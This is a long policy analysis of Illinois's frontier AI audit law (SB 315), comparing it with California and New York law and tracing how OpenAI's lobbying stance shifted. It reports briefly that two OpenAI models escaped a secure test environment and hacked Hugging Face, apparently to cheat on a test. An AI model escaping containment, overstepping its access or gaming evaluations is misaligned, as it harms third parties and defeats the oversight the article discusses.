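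The auditor compares the framework with the company's records and finds no test results. If it judges the omission material, its report must describe what happened, give the company's explanation, and recommend ways to improve compliance. The act does not define "material", but an auditor would find it hard to treat a skipped test for biological weapons as minor. The auditor must also assess the company's controls, and would probably ask whether anyone responsible for safety had the power to stop the release.

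The auditor cannot fine the company, but the attorney general can seek up to $1 million if the company fails to follow its own framework. The attorney general could perhaps seek more if the company also lied, since a court might treat the lie as a second violation. The act itself gives nobody the power to make the company run the test or withdraw the model.

The company could have avoided most of this trouble by dropping the promise first, and an auditor might then have found nothing wrong. The act requires the company to publish and justify a material change within 30 days, but does not expressly make it wait before acting on the change.

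A second company's framework might promise only to consult outside experts "where appropriate". If the company consulted nobody and released its model, the auditor would have no violation to report on that point. A framework that ignored one of the ten required subjects would break the act, but the act sets no minimum standard for how well a developer covers them. The auditor's recommendations also concern compliance. The act lists what an audit report must contain and doesn't forbid additions, so an auditor who thought the framework dangerously thin could perhaps say so, but no penalty would follow.

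The Illinois audit therefore checks only compliance. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June also included an assessment of whether the precautions are good enough. Without one, companies have a reason to promise little and to be vague, since they can be fined for breaking a promise and vague promises are hard to break. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), which supports the law, makes the related complaint that some existing frameworks say only that the company "may" seek outside advice. Publication creates some pressure to promise more, because anyone can compare the frameworks and a company has to defend publicly any decision to weaken its own.

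### How it compares with California and New York

Most of the act's structure comes from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered, among others, models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the state later amended it to match California's law. The comparison below draws mainly on the Illinois text and on Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares all three laws with the June federal draft. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* compares how the states enforce them.

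| Provision | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (as amended) | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Report on each new frontier model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
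| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Outside compliance audit | No | No | Every year, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel | None named by Future of Privacy Forum | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel |
| Ownership filing with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
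| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

Apart from the audit, Illinois added little that wasn't already law in at least one of the other two states. New York's legislature had also passed an audit rule, but dropped it in later negotiations. So Hashim is right that Illinois went further than any state before it, but almost entirely because of the audit. A developer that already complied with the other two laws would have little more to do until 2028.

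### How the bill passed

State Senator Mary Edly-Allen had introduced other frontier-safety bills before SB 315 became one. Legilist's *Artificial Intelligence Bills* lists two of them, SB 3261 and SB 3312, as still in committee. SB 3312 already had the final act's title and would also have set up a consortium to build a public cloud computing service, according to the Illinois General Assembly's summary. Lawmakers then put a frontier-safety text into SB 315, which had started in January 2025 as technical changes to a lending law (Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement* records the original purpose).

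Edly-Allen's colleagues announced the new version on 13 May 2026 as part of a package of eight AI bills. The Senate passed it 52–5 the following week. The House passed it on 27 May, by 110–0 according to *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026) by the software company Airia. Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

*Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the debate. OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the bill, and OpenAI presented it as a step towards a national standard. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project told senators that three leading companies had found, in their own safety evaluations, that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. The Daily Herald reported from the signing that Daniel Didech, who defended the bill in the House, compared it with the safeguards that governments had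 created for cars, electricity and air travel.

Anthropic and the Secure AI Project also helped shape the text. Along with Senate Republicans and the emergency management agency, they asked for amendments that specified who could carry out an audit, what it should cover and how developers could protect confidential material. The amendments also moved the start of audits from 2027 to 2028.

Five trade groups opposed the bill or its audit rule: TechNet, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the Chamber of Progress and the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies. Jeremy Kudon, who runs the American Innovators Network, called audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers. The $500 million revenue threshold exempts almost all such companies for now, but Kudon responded that this would soon not be much money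 in AI.

Kudon also warned that start-ups which adapt other companies' models could become frontier developers. The act's wording gives this some support, because it doesn't clearly say whether a start-up that fine-tunes a model must count the operations the original developer used. If it must, a small company could have to produce transparency and incident reports, but it would still be exempt from the audits and the attorney general's penalties.

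Kudon also complained that the three states were supposed to follow the same framework in this first year of frontier laws, and that the Illinois audits departed from it. This complaint bears more directly on Hashim's argument. A company that mainly feared a patchwork of state rules could tolerate three nearly identical laws, but Illinois had now made one of them different.

### Are there any auditors to hire?

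The opponents' most practical objection was that nobody was ready to do the audits. No official body certified frontier-AI auditors, and there was no agreed audit method or safety standard. When John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, first saw the bill, he said he could find nothing in it to stop his "next-door neighbor" from being an auditor. The amendments addressed his objection by adding the competence requirement. A week later, TechNet's Ninia Linero said private auditors would still have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification.

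The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights called the objection weak for two reasons. First, companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and the law gives them a reason to develop the missing expertise. Second, the audit is modest, because it checks only whether a company follows its own published framework and does not require anyone to determine how safe a model is.

The second reply answers much of Linero's complaint. An auditor doesn't need a national safety standard to establish whether the biologists in the example tested the virus risk, because that is a question of fact. Other parts of the job need judgment, such as deciding whether a deviation is material or whether the head of safety has enough authority. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase familiar from financial auditing, where professional bodies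 have written such standards. The first auditors of frontier AI will have to work out many of theirs while doing the audits.

The first reply is a prediction that nobody could test by December 2026. Penalties give developers a strong reason to find an auditor, since the act makes no exception for a shortage of auditors. But a developer facing that deadline would want a firm that could finish in time, and might prefer a less thorough one. The NYU center suggests that the state's emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. That would help with the missing standards and give the attorney general something to cite if a developer hired a careless auditor.

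### Models below the compute threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan, 2026). This weakens all three state laws. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of what AI could do, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report on remarks by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish.

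The Illinois count includes later stages of training, so a model that took 6 × 10^25 operations at first and another 5 × 10^25 in later stages would cross the threshold. Anthropic's figures seem to include those stages too. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, cites a clarification that the figures cover reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to do tasks well, and quotes Anthropic as adding that many models used "considerably less" than 10^26 operations.

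The act would require nothing of a company with no models above the threshold, however large its revenue. Anthropic probably has at least one, since "most" suggests exceptions, and a commenter on the LessWrong post thought Mythos could be one. A single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, and Anthropic would then have to file its ownership statement, protect whistleblowers, publish a framework and hire an auditor.

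Those duties, including transparency reports, summaries of internal risks and incident reports, would apply only to the company's frontier models. The framework has to cover only those models, and the auditor checks compliance with the framework. Anthropic would not have to give Illinois a report when it released a Claude model below the threshold. If that model later helped someone to kill 60 people, the act would encourage but not require Anthropic to report the incident. Under the whistleblower section, the danger an employee reports must come from a catastrophic risk, which by definition involves a frontier model. An employee worried about a smaller model would have to rely on the general protections in the Whistleblower Act.

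Outsiders would also struggle to tell which models the act covers. AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, and the act does not list it among the required disclosures, although the emergency management agency can ask for more information in the annual filing. From 2028 an auditor could check the compute figures, but only at a company that already accepts that it has at least one frontier model.

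This makes the audits less valuable in a negotiation than Hashim's phrase "table stakes" suggests. If safety advocates gave them up in a federal deal, they would lose checks on only some of the leading companies' models, and that share could shrink as developers learn to train capable models with less computing. McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and said a rule based only on 10^26 operations could miss capable models. Anthropic called that number a starting point when it backed SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

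A lower threshold would cover more models immediately, but it too would become less effective as algorithms improve. Illinois could instead require large developers to cover every general-purpose model they release, though this would mean paperwork for many harmless ones. Either change would need a new law. The emergency management agency can recommend updates to the act, but its first report is not due until January 2029.

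## Has OpenAI changed its stance on AI laws?

In April 2026 OpenAI testified for an Illinois bill that would have protected AI developers from lawsuits over catastrophes. About a month later it disowned that protection and endorsed SB 315, including its provisions on audits. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, the lead article of its mid-May edition, welcomed the switch. Hashim wrote that OpenAI might have come to appreciate the stakes, or that Chris Lehane, its head of public affairs, might be "simply reading the room".

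OpenAI had been one of the companies asking Congress to override state laws. If it is now willing to accept binding federal rules, opponents of regulation have lost a powerful ally. Hashim's argument would be stronger if the state laws were the reason OpenAI changed its position.

### The liability shield in SB 3444

The April bill, SB 3444, applied to models trained with more than $100 million of computing, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that developers of these models would not have been liable if a model caused the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The protection also covered cases in which a model materially helped someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear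 weapon.

To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report on its model, and it must not have caused the harm "intentionally or recklessly". It could redact both documents to protect trade secrets and security, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The bill contained no way to enforce the safety protocol.

SB 3444 would have given developers the most protection in the worst disasters. Suppose a terrorist used a chatbot's instructions to make a nerve agent that injured 150 people. The victims might sue the developer for negligence, meaning that it took less care than a reasonable company would have. Under the bill, they would have lost unless they could prove something worse, such as recklessness, which usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. If the attack had injured 60 people and done little damage to property, the shield would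 not have applied and the victims could have sued for negligence as usual.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law typically ignores state of mind when a highly dangerous activity causes harm, so the bill set "the bar very low". Gabriel Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible", and Charlie Bullock, who wrote *AI Federalism*, considered it a contender for the worst state AI bill ever. Anthropic also opposed the bill, and Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local lobbying, said transparency laws should not give developers a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

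OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer testified for SB 3444 and warned against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements". A company spokesperson praised the bill for focusing on serious harm without keeping the technology from people and businesses. The bill's sponsor described it as "an initiative of OpenAI", so the company may have done more than support it.

### Niedermeyer's second testimony

In May, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony shared with Transformer, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards. It had been "silent" on the safe harbor, and some people had mistaken this for an endorsement.

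This explanation is hard to accept in full. OpenAI's quoted statements from April don't mention the shield, so its claim to have said nothing about it may be literally true. But the shield was the most important part of the bill, and people normally assume that a company testifying for a bill wants its main provision. OpenAI could also have corrected the misunderstanding when Munis reported the criticism in April, but a spokesperson replied that the company strongly supported efforts to improve transparency and reduce risk. The disavowal came a month later, after the outrage.

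OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315 was clearer. Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, said that without federal action, state laws like this one were "helping to create a de facto nationwide approach" (Moore, 2026, *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations*). Hashim believed this was the first time OpenAI had endorsed outside audits in a state bill. An OpenAI spokesperson told Transformer that the company would do all it could to get the bill enacted.

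SB 315 was still less strict than SB 3261, which Anthropic had backed. SB 3261 would also have required child protection plans and made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Edly-Allen, the sponsor of SB 3261, attributed the switch to SB 315 to "recommendations and red lines" from the negotiations. Moore did not report who set the red lines. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had hired lobbyists in Springfield, the state capital.

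### What OpenAI had asked for before

OpenAI publicly opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. In March 2025, it asked the federal government to preempt state AI laws, arguing that they risked "bogging down innovation", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025). The voluntary framework it proposed in return would have set no rules. Fortune (2025) described it as a single "front door" through which companies could deal with the federal government's security and economic experts.

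That August, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, Lehane sent Governor Newsom a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025). Lehane asked California to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced it would sign the European code and was already working with CAISI, so it would have satisfied California's law without doing anything more. California would have depended on European officials or a voluntary federal agreement to protect its residents.

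OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 that year, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). By September 2026, Lehane was listing SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported", which leaves out the reported lobbying.

### Reverse federalism

Lehane explained the new approach to Politico a week after OpenAI endorsed SB 315. *The next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (Bordelon, 2026) called it a "backup strategy" for an industry whose push for friendly federal legislation was failing. OpenAI would lobby a "critical mass" of large states to pass matching laws, which together would work as a national standard. Lehane called this "reverse federalism". Gizmodo was more critical and described it as AI companies trying to "work the refs".

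The plan depends on companies finding it easier to follow one set of rules everywhere than to run a separate system for each state. If California, New York and Illinois require nearly the same things, a developer that complies with all three has little reason to behave differently in Ohio. Congress can then copy the shared rules into federal law. Until it does, developers get most of the benefits of a national standard, provided no large state adopts different rules.

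This fits Hashim's account of how states came to matter. OpenAI turned to them because it could not get what it wanted in Washington. But its new position probably also helped Illinois pass a stronger law. New York lawmakers removed an audit rule from the original version of the RAISE Act because the industry opposed it. A similar rule survived the trade groups' opposition in Illinois, where two of the largest developers were in favour. OpenAI changed its position before the Illinois law passed, so the change cannot have been a reaction to its passage, although the company could see that audits were gaining support.

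### The June blueprint

OpenAI published its proposal for a federal law on 2 June 2026, in the same week as Trump's order on testing frontier models. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats the three state laws as the foundation for federal legislation, "not its endpoint". Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers, pay for annual compliance audits and secure their unreleased model weights. OpenAI also wrote that there should be no "blanket safe harbors" from liability, which rules out the SB 3444 shield but perhaps not a narrower one.

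The largest addition was a mandatory government test. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI would examine what a model could do and how well its safeguards worked, then recommend improvements. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them.

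Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI could not block a release. OpenAI argued on practical grounds that a new institution should take on duties gradually and should not become a single gatekeeper. But OpenAI also wrote that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to any one lab. A lab could still read a government report that its new model was dangerous, publish a reply and release the model the same day. The publicity might deter the lab, and anyone who later sued could use the report.

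OpenAI also wanted outside bodies certified by CAISI to make periodic technical assessments of the leading developers. These would cover models used only inside a company, how well its safeguards work, and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. This comes closer to an adequacy assessment than the Illinois audit does. The findings would go to CAISI, but the blueprint does not require anyone to act on them.

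SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's proposal to give this work to CAISI departed from Trump's order, which relied on the National Security Agency. OpenAI still supported preemption. It wanted Congress to override state laws on the same frontier risks once the full framework was in place, while states kept their power over subjects such as child safety and electricity.

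OpenAI was therefore offering much more than before. In March 2025 it wanted preemption in return for a voluntary scheme, and fifteen months later it was prepared to accept audits, incident reports and compulsory testing. Hashim's bargaining argument predicts this change, but the state laws can explain only part of it. The audits and incident reports follow state models. None of the three states requires a government test before release, so OpenAI had another reason to offer one. The blueprint cites growing abilities in hacking and biology and early signs of recursive self-improvement.

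### Three explanations and what each predicts

If OpenAI's leaders had changed their minds about the danger, they would probably support rules that cost the company money or slow it down, including rules nobody is pressing them to accept. They might also give up some control over when to release a model.

If OpenAI was following public opinion, we would expect its position to shift after scandals and expect it to support mainly popular bills likely to pass anyway. Transformer's mid-May edition noted two new polls that found overwhelming public support for mandatory safety testing.

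The remaining possibility is that OpenAI always wanted one set of rules for the whole country and went through the states because Congress was stuck. In that case, it would be expected to support state laws that resemble each other, resist those that go further, and keep asking for eventual federal preemption. This would explain why it endorsed both SB 3444 and SB 315, since its stated reason each time was to help build a national standard.

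### What OpenAI backed after June

Lehane's post of 15 July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), fits the preference for uniform rules very well. Lehane urged states to stay with published frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, and to leave national security decisions and highly technical reviews to federal experts. Adding more state requirements, Lehane warned, would lead to "policy creep". Yet only Illinois, the strictest state, required audits at that point, and OpenAI treated its rule as part of the standard. A company that cared only about uniformity would have sided with the trade groups that wanted Illinois to match the other two states.

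Five weeks later, on 21 August, OpenAI called on California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour such as breaking into computer systems. It also asked for tougher cybersecurity rules. Asking one state to go further than the others is difficult to reconcile with the July warning about policy creep, unless OpenAI expected other states to follow.

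The timing favours the public-opinion explanation. In July, two OpenAI models had escaped a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find information that would help them cheat on a test. But the accident could also have changed minds inside the company. OpenAI said its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", so it was asking the state to require something expensive.

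Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the expense might protect OpenAI by creating a "moat" against smaller competitors. OpenAI had already paid for many of the safeguards, and a new law would make its rivals pay too. The argument is weaker for start-ups, because SB 53's heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The rivals most likely to bear the cost are other large developers. Kimura also accepted that the safeguards might be needed.

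On 4 September, legislators from California, New York and Illinois cited the Hugging Face attack when they asked the leading companies to agree on a safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Five days later, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane called on Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned and offered to work with other labs on voluntary standards in the meantime. OpenAI also emailed congressional offices that day to urge them to act, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

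Lehane endorsed four California bills in the same post, writing that OpenAI had earlier declined to back some of them but had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. The most telling line, compared with the July post, is "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place".

OpenAI gave up little by endorsing the bills. All four had already passed the legislature, and Newsom signed two that same day, according to CIO Dive. One of the two, SB 813, sets up independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI systems, but the California State Senate describes the scheme as voluntary. The other, AB 1405, regulates auditors. A third bill, AB 1864, regulates companies that make synthetic DNA. Only SB 1119, on chatbots used by children, would put substantial duties on OpenAI. The company had supported that bill in a letter of 28 August, *Senate Bill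 1119* (2026). Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* reports that Altman tried to speak with Newsom in the week before the bill passed, to influence the state's chatbot rules.

Even so, OpenAI disagreed with much of its industry. The California State Assembly committee that analysed SB 813 recorded opposition from various technology trade associations.

The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* was more critical, describing OpenAI's principle as "which state rules, not whether". It noted that OpenAI had said nothing about a Florida proposal for criminal penalties, including a power to suspend AI companies from operating there. A few days' silence proves little, especially as Florida's attorney general, who made the proposal, was already suing OpenAI. *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026)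 raised a more awkward fact: OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund Leading the Future, a political committee that wanted to override state AI laws. OpenAI says it does not direct the committee.

The most significant endorsement came on 15 September, when Lehane said OpenAI could support part of the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July. That part would require leading developers to let IVOs examine their work. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* treated this as backing for the measure, but Lehane committed only to that provision. 新浪财经's *OpenAI支持国会两党AI安全法案，首次赞成强制引入第三方* (2026), a Chinese news brief, wrongly called it the company's first public support for federally required outside assessments. OpenAI had already proposed them in its June blueprint, but it was now supporting a provision in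 a bill, which is harder to abandon than a policy paper.

The bill would also create a single national standard, so OpenAI's support for the provision is consistent with what it had wanted since March 2025. That aim hardly changed in those eighteen months, but the duties OpenAI would accept grew a great deal. A wish for uniform rules does not explain that growth, since a weak national law would have been just as uniform. Either conviction or public pressure could explain it, and the evidence does not separate them well, because the same events alarmed both the public and the company's researchers. The June blueprint is modest evidence for conviction, as OpenAI proposed compulsory testing before the Hugging Face attack embarrassed it.

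A better test is whether OpenAI would let someone else stop it from releasing a model. In June, an aide to Trahan told Transformer that the bill would make companies do whatever an IVO considered necessary to reduce catastrophic risks (*The best AI bill yet may not get far*). That would go well beyond OpenAI's blueprint, which left every release decision to the developer. In September, Lehane wrote that governments should set shared standards for when development should slow or stop, but he did not propose giving any government the power to halt a release.

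## Did federal inaction cause the states to pass stronger laws?

Hashim's second claim, that the lack of a federal law left room for stronger state laws, can mean two things. The first is that no federal law stopped the states. This is plainly true. Congress had not enacted a moratorium or any other limit on state laws about frontier AI, so California, New York and Illinois could write theirs as they chose. The second is that the campaign in Washington provoked the states into passing laws they would otherwise have rejected or weakened.

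Opponents of regulation didn't block any federal law that was about to override the states, and they wanted the bills that would have done so. The states' freedom to act therefore isn't enough to show that the campaign backfired, and Hashim's case has to rest at least partly on the campaign having provoked them. The states also had the same freedom in 2024, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, in 2025, when New York's governor set about cutting back her state's frontier bill, and in 2026, when Illinois passed its audit requirement, so it can't by itself explain why the results differed.

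### What state officials said and passed

Officials behind the state laws usually blamed federal inaction. Mary Edly-Allen, the Senate sponsor of SB 315, said at its signing, "We are not willing to wait for Congress to act" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Governor Pritzker complained of a lack of federal leadership and of a "mindless rush to riches" among technology executives, CBS News reported. Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote California's SB 813, said his state was leading because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

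Most of these remarks are about the gap, not the campaign. Scott Wiener came closer to addressing the campaign in February 2026, when he called it "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do nothing too (Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026)). The most direct evidence of provocation comes from Governor Newsom. In March 2026 he signed an order requiring AI companies to adopt safety and privacy guardrails, and said it was a response to the Trump administration's moves to limit state regulation (CBS News' *California imposes new AI regulations on businesses*).

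Newsom had a political reason to present it that way. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) calls him a likely presidential contender in 2028, and a Democrat with that ambition gains from a public fight with Trump. Newsom had signed SB 53 more than two months before Trump's December order, so the order can't explain California's main frontier AI law. Edly-Allen dismissed Trump's threat, telling the Associated Press, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." This suggests that the threat did little to deter or motivate her.

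State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and some of the sponsors were Republicans, according to *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy, 2026). But few of the resulting laws concern catastrophes. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon restricted how chatbots interact with people, especially children. Connecticut, Washington and Utah required developers to embed data in AI-made images and video so that users can identify them. On 30 September, California barred employers from relying only on AI to fire or discipline someone, and required companies that sell synthetic genes to check who their customers are, according to *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

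These laws are weak evidence of defiance because the White House had said it would not go after state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that most of the hundreds of state AI laws had little substance, such as those setting up study committees, or placed no duties on companies that develop or use AI. Levy found that legislators had also scaled back their proposals after governors vetoed or derailed broader ones. So the states passed more laws in 2026, but these were often narrower than earlier bills.

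### Audits were on the agenda before the campaign

California was considering a strict AI bill before the campaign began, which is evidence against the idea that the campaign provoked states into passing strict laws. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before Adam Thierer proposed a moratorium. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill originally required third-party audits, the same feature that made SB 315 stand out two years later. In New York, the RAISE Act also predated the House's passage of the moratorium. *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*, published by Transformer in June 2025, says the newsletter first covered the bill that January, four months before the House vote.

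The fight over SB 1047 seems to have made the next bills milder. The Carnegie Endowment (July 2025) compared frontier bills in California, New York and Michigan and found that they emphasized transparency more and liability less, partly because of that controversy. SB 53 then lost some provisions after lobbying by technology companies (Winshell 2025, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*). By the end of 2025 similar bills were also advancing in Massachusetts and Illinois (The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*).

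The states were therefore trying to regulate frontier models before anyone in Congress tried to stop them, and the federal campaign was partly a reaction to their bills. For most of the next two years, resistance in the state capitals also got the companies what they wanted, as each new frontier law was weaker than its first draft.

### New York's rewritten law

New York is the hardest case for Hashim's argument to explain. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original RAISE Act required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted report. It also banned them from deploying a frontier model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The ban went further than the audits, because a company could have followed its own safety plan and still broken the law by releasing a dangerous model. None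 of the three state frontier laws contains such a ban.

Lobbying began soon after the legislature passed the bill in June 2025. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called on Governor Hochul to veto it, saying it would be "an eviction notice" for the state's AI start-ups, although it applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train advanced models. The Computer & Communications Industry Association also asked for a veto. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, was reportedly planning a six-figure campaign against this and other AI bills in New York. Alex Bores, a sponsor of the bill, said that people from Andreessen Horowitz were phoning New York's members of Congress to ask them to oppose it publicly. Anthropic's Jack Clark also had concerns, including that some definitions were too broad and that the bill could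 hurt smaller companies.

Hochul negotiated changes to the bill instead of vetoing it. According to City & State (2025), she began by offering to replace it with a text almost identical to SB 53 and at first treated this as her best offer. Legislators won some provisions back, but the act she signed on 19 December had lost the deployment ban and the audit requirement. Cooley and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights report that the audit requirement was removed in the later negotiations. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* records only that the bill had an audit requirement when legislators introduced it and that the final law had none.

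Hochul objected in a memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to industry pressure on one side and sponsors who wanted stronger rules on the other. IAPP's *The new frontier* describes the outcome as an example of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other states align their laws with California's. Both explanations can be true, because City & State points out that powerful developers had already secured significant changes to SB 53, so by copying it Hochul gave them a text they had helped to soften.

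The timing also counts against the idea that federal attacks provoked states into passing stronger laws. Trump signed his order against state AI laws on 11 December, and Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline* reported both the order and Hochul's attempt to rewrite the RAISE Act. If federal attacks made Democratic leaders defend strict state laws, Hochul should have defended the act that week, but she was negotiating to weaken it. The order didn't scare her into a veto either, as she signed a frontier AI law eight days after Trump threatened to sue states over such laws.

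### Colorado's retreat

Colorado's 2024 act aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as who gets a job, a loan or medical care, so it was not a frontier law. Companies would have had to assess the effects of these systems, manage their risks, review them every year and notify the people affected.

Forrest and Caravello (2026) describe the legal challenge to the act in *AI Policy Update*, a law-firm podcast. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, arguing that the act violated the First Amendment by forcing AI systems to adopt the state's views. The Justice Department asked to join on xAI's side on 24 April, in the Trump administration's first court action against a state AI law. It argued that the act's measures to prevent discrimination would make companies discriminate. Three days later, a federal magistrate judge paused enforcement with the agreement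 of both sides.

By 13 May legislators had sent Governor Jared Polis a replacement, SB 189, which became law that month. Companies must still tell people when an automated system influences an important decision about them, but they no longer have to do impact assessments or annual reviews. They have 60 days to correct a violation before the state can enforce the law. The law covers only systems that "materially" influence a decision, which seems to set a higher bar than the original act did. General chatbots are exempt if nobody markets them for such decisions and their terms of use forbid using them that way. The new law takes effect in January 2027.

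The federal government was only partly responsible for weakening the law. Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original act in 2024. Legislators had already tried to amend it, failed to agree, and postponed it from February to 30 June 2026, so they needed to settle the matter that spring with or without a lawsuit. Levy also attributes the weaker law to pressure from Polis. The suit probably helped those who wanted to weaken the law, but they already had the governor's support.

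### Utah, Florida and Virginia

The White House had more influence over Republican legislators. When some of them in Utah were considering a bill modelled on the California and New York frontier laws, the White House sent them a one-sentence memo saying that it was "categorically opposed", and progress stalled, Levy reported. This is the clearest case of federal pressure stopping a frontier-safety bill. A law from a Republican-led state would also have helped safety advocates present such rules as more than a Democratic project.

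In Florida the target was Governor Ron DeSantis's "Bill of Rights" for AI, which would have given parents control over their children's access to companion chatbots and required companies to tell customers when they were talking to an AI. The state House refused to advance it. House Speaker Daniel Perez cited Trump's view that Washington should set the rules for AI. DeSantis replied that Washington wasn't doing so, according to Levy.

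Perez's explanation gives Hashim some indirect support. If one state held back because it considered the subject a federal matter, an actual federal law might have held back others. But in Florida the opponents got this restraint without a federal law. Perez also went further than the White House had asked, since the administration had said it would leave child-protection laws alone.

Virginia's legislators held back on AI bills partly because of the threat to broadband funds, according to MultiState. The Commerce Department had by then missed its 90-day deadline to name the state laws it considered onerous. As of mid-June, though, Levy had seen no sign that the White House had sued a state itself or withheld any money.

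Hashim had predicted in December that "blue states like California and New York" would probably ignore Trump's order. He was right, but the pressure worked in places where Trump had allies or where legislators worried about losing federal money. These wins helped AI developers only a little, because a company that has to publish a safety framework for California, New York and Illinois gains little if Utah does not require one. Dougherty reported that Illinois lawmakers estimate those three states have about 20 percent of the US population but 40 percent of its AI market.

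### Why the audits survived in Illinois

New York dropped its audit rule and Illinois kept one. Congress had passed nothing in either case, and the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed both bills, so something else must have changed between December 2025 and May 2026.

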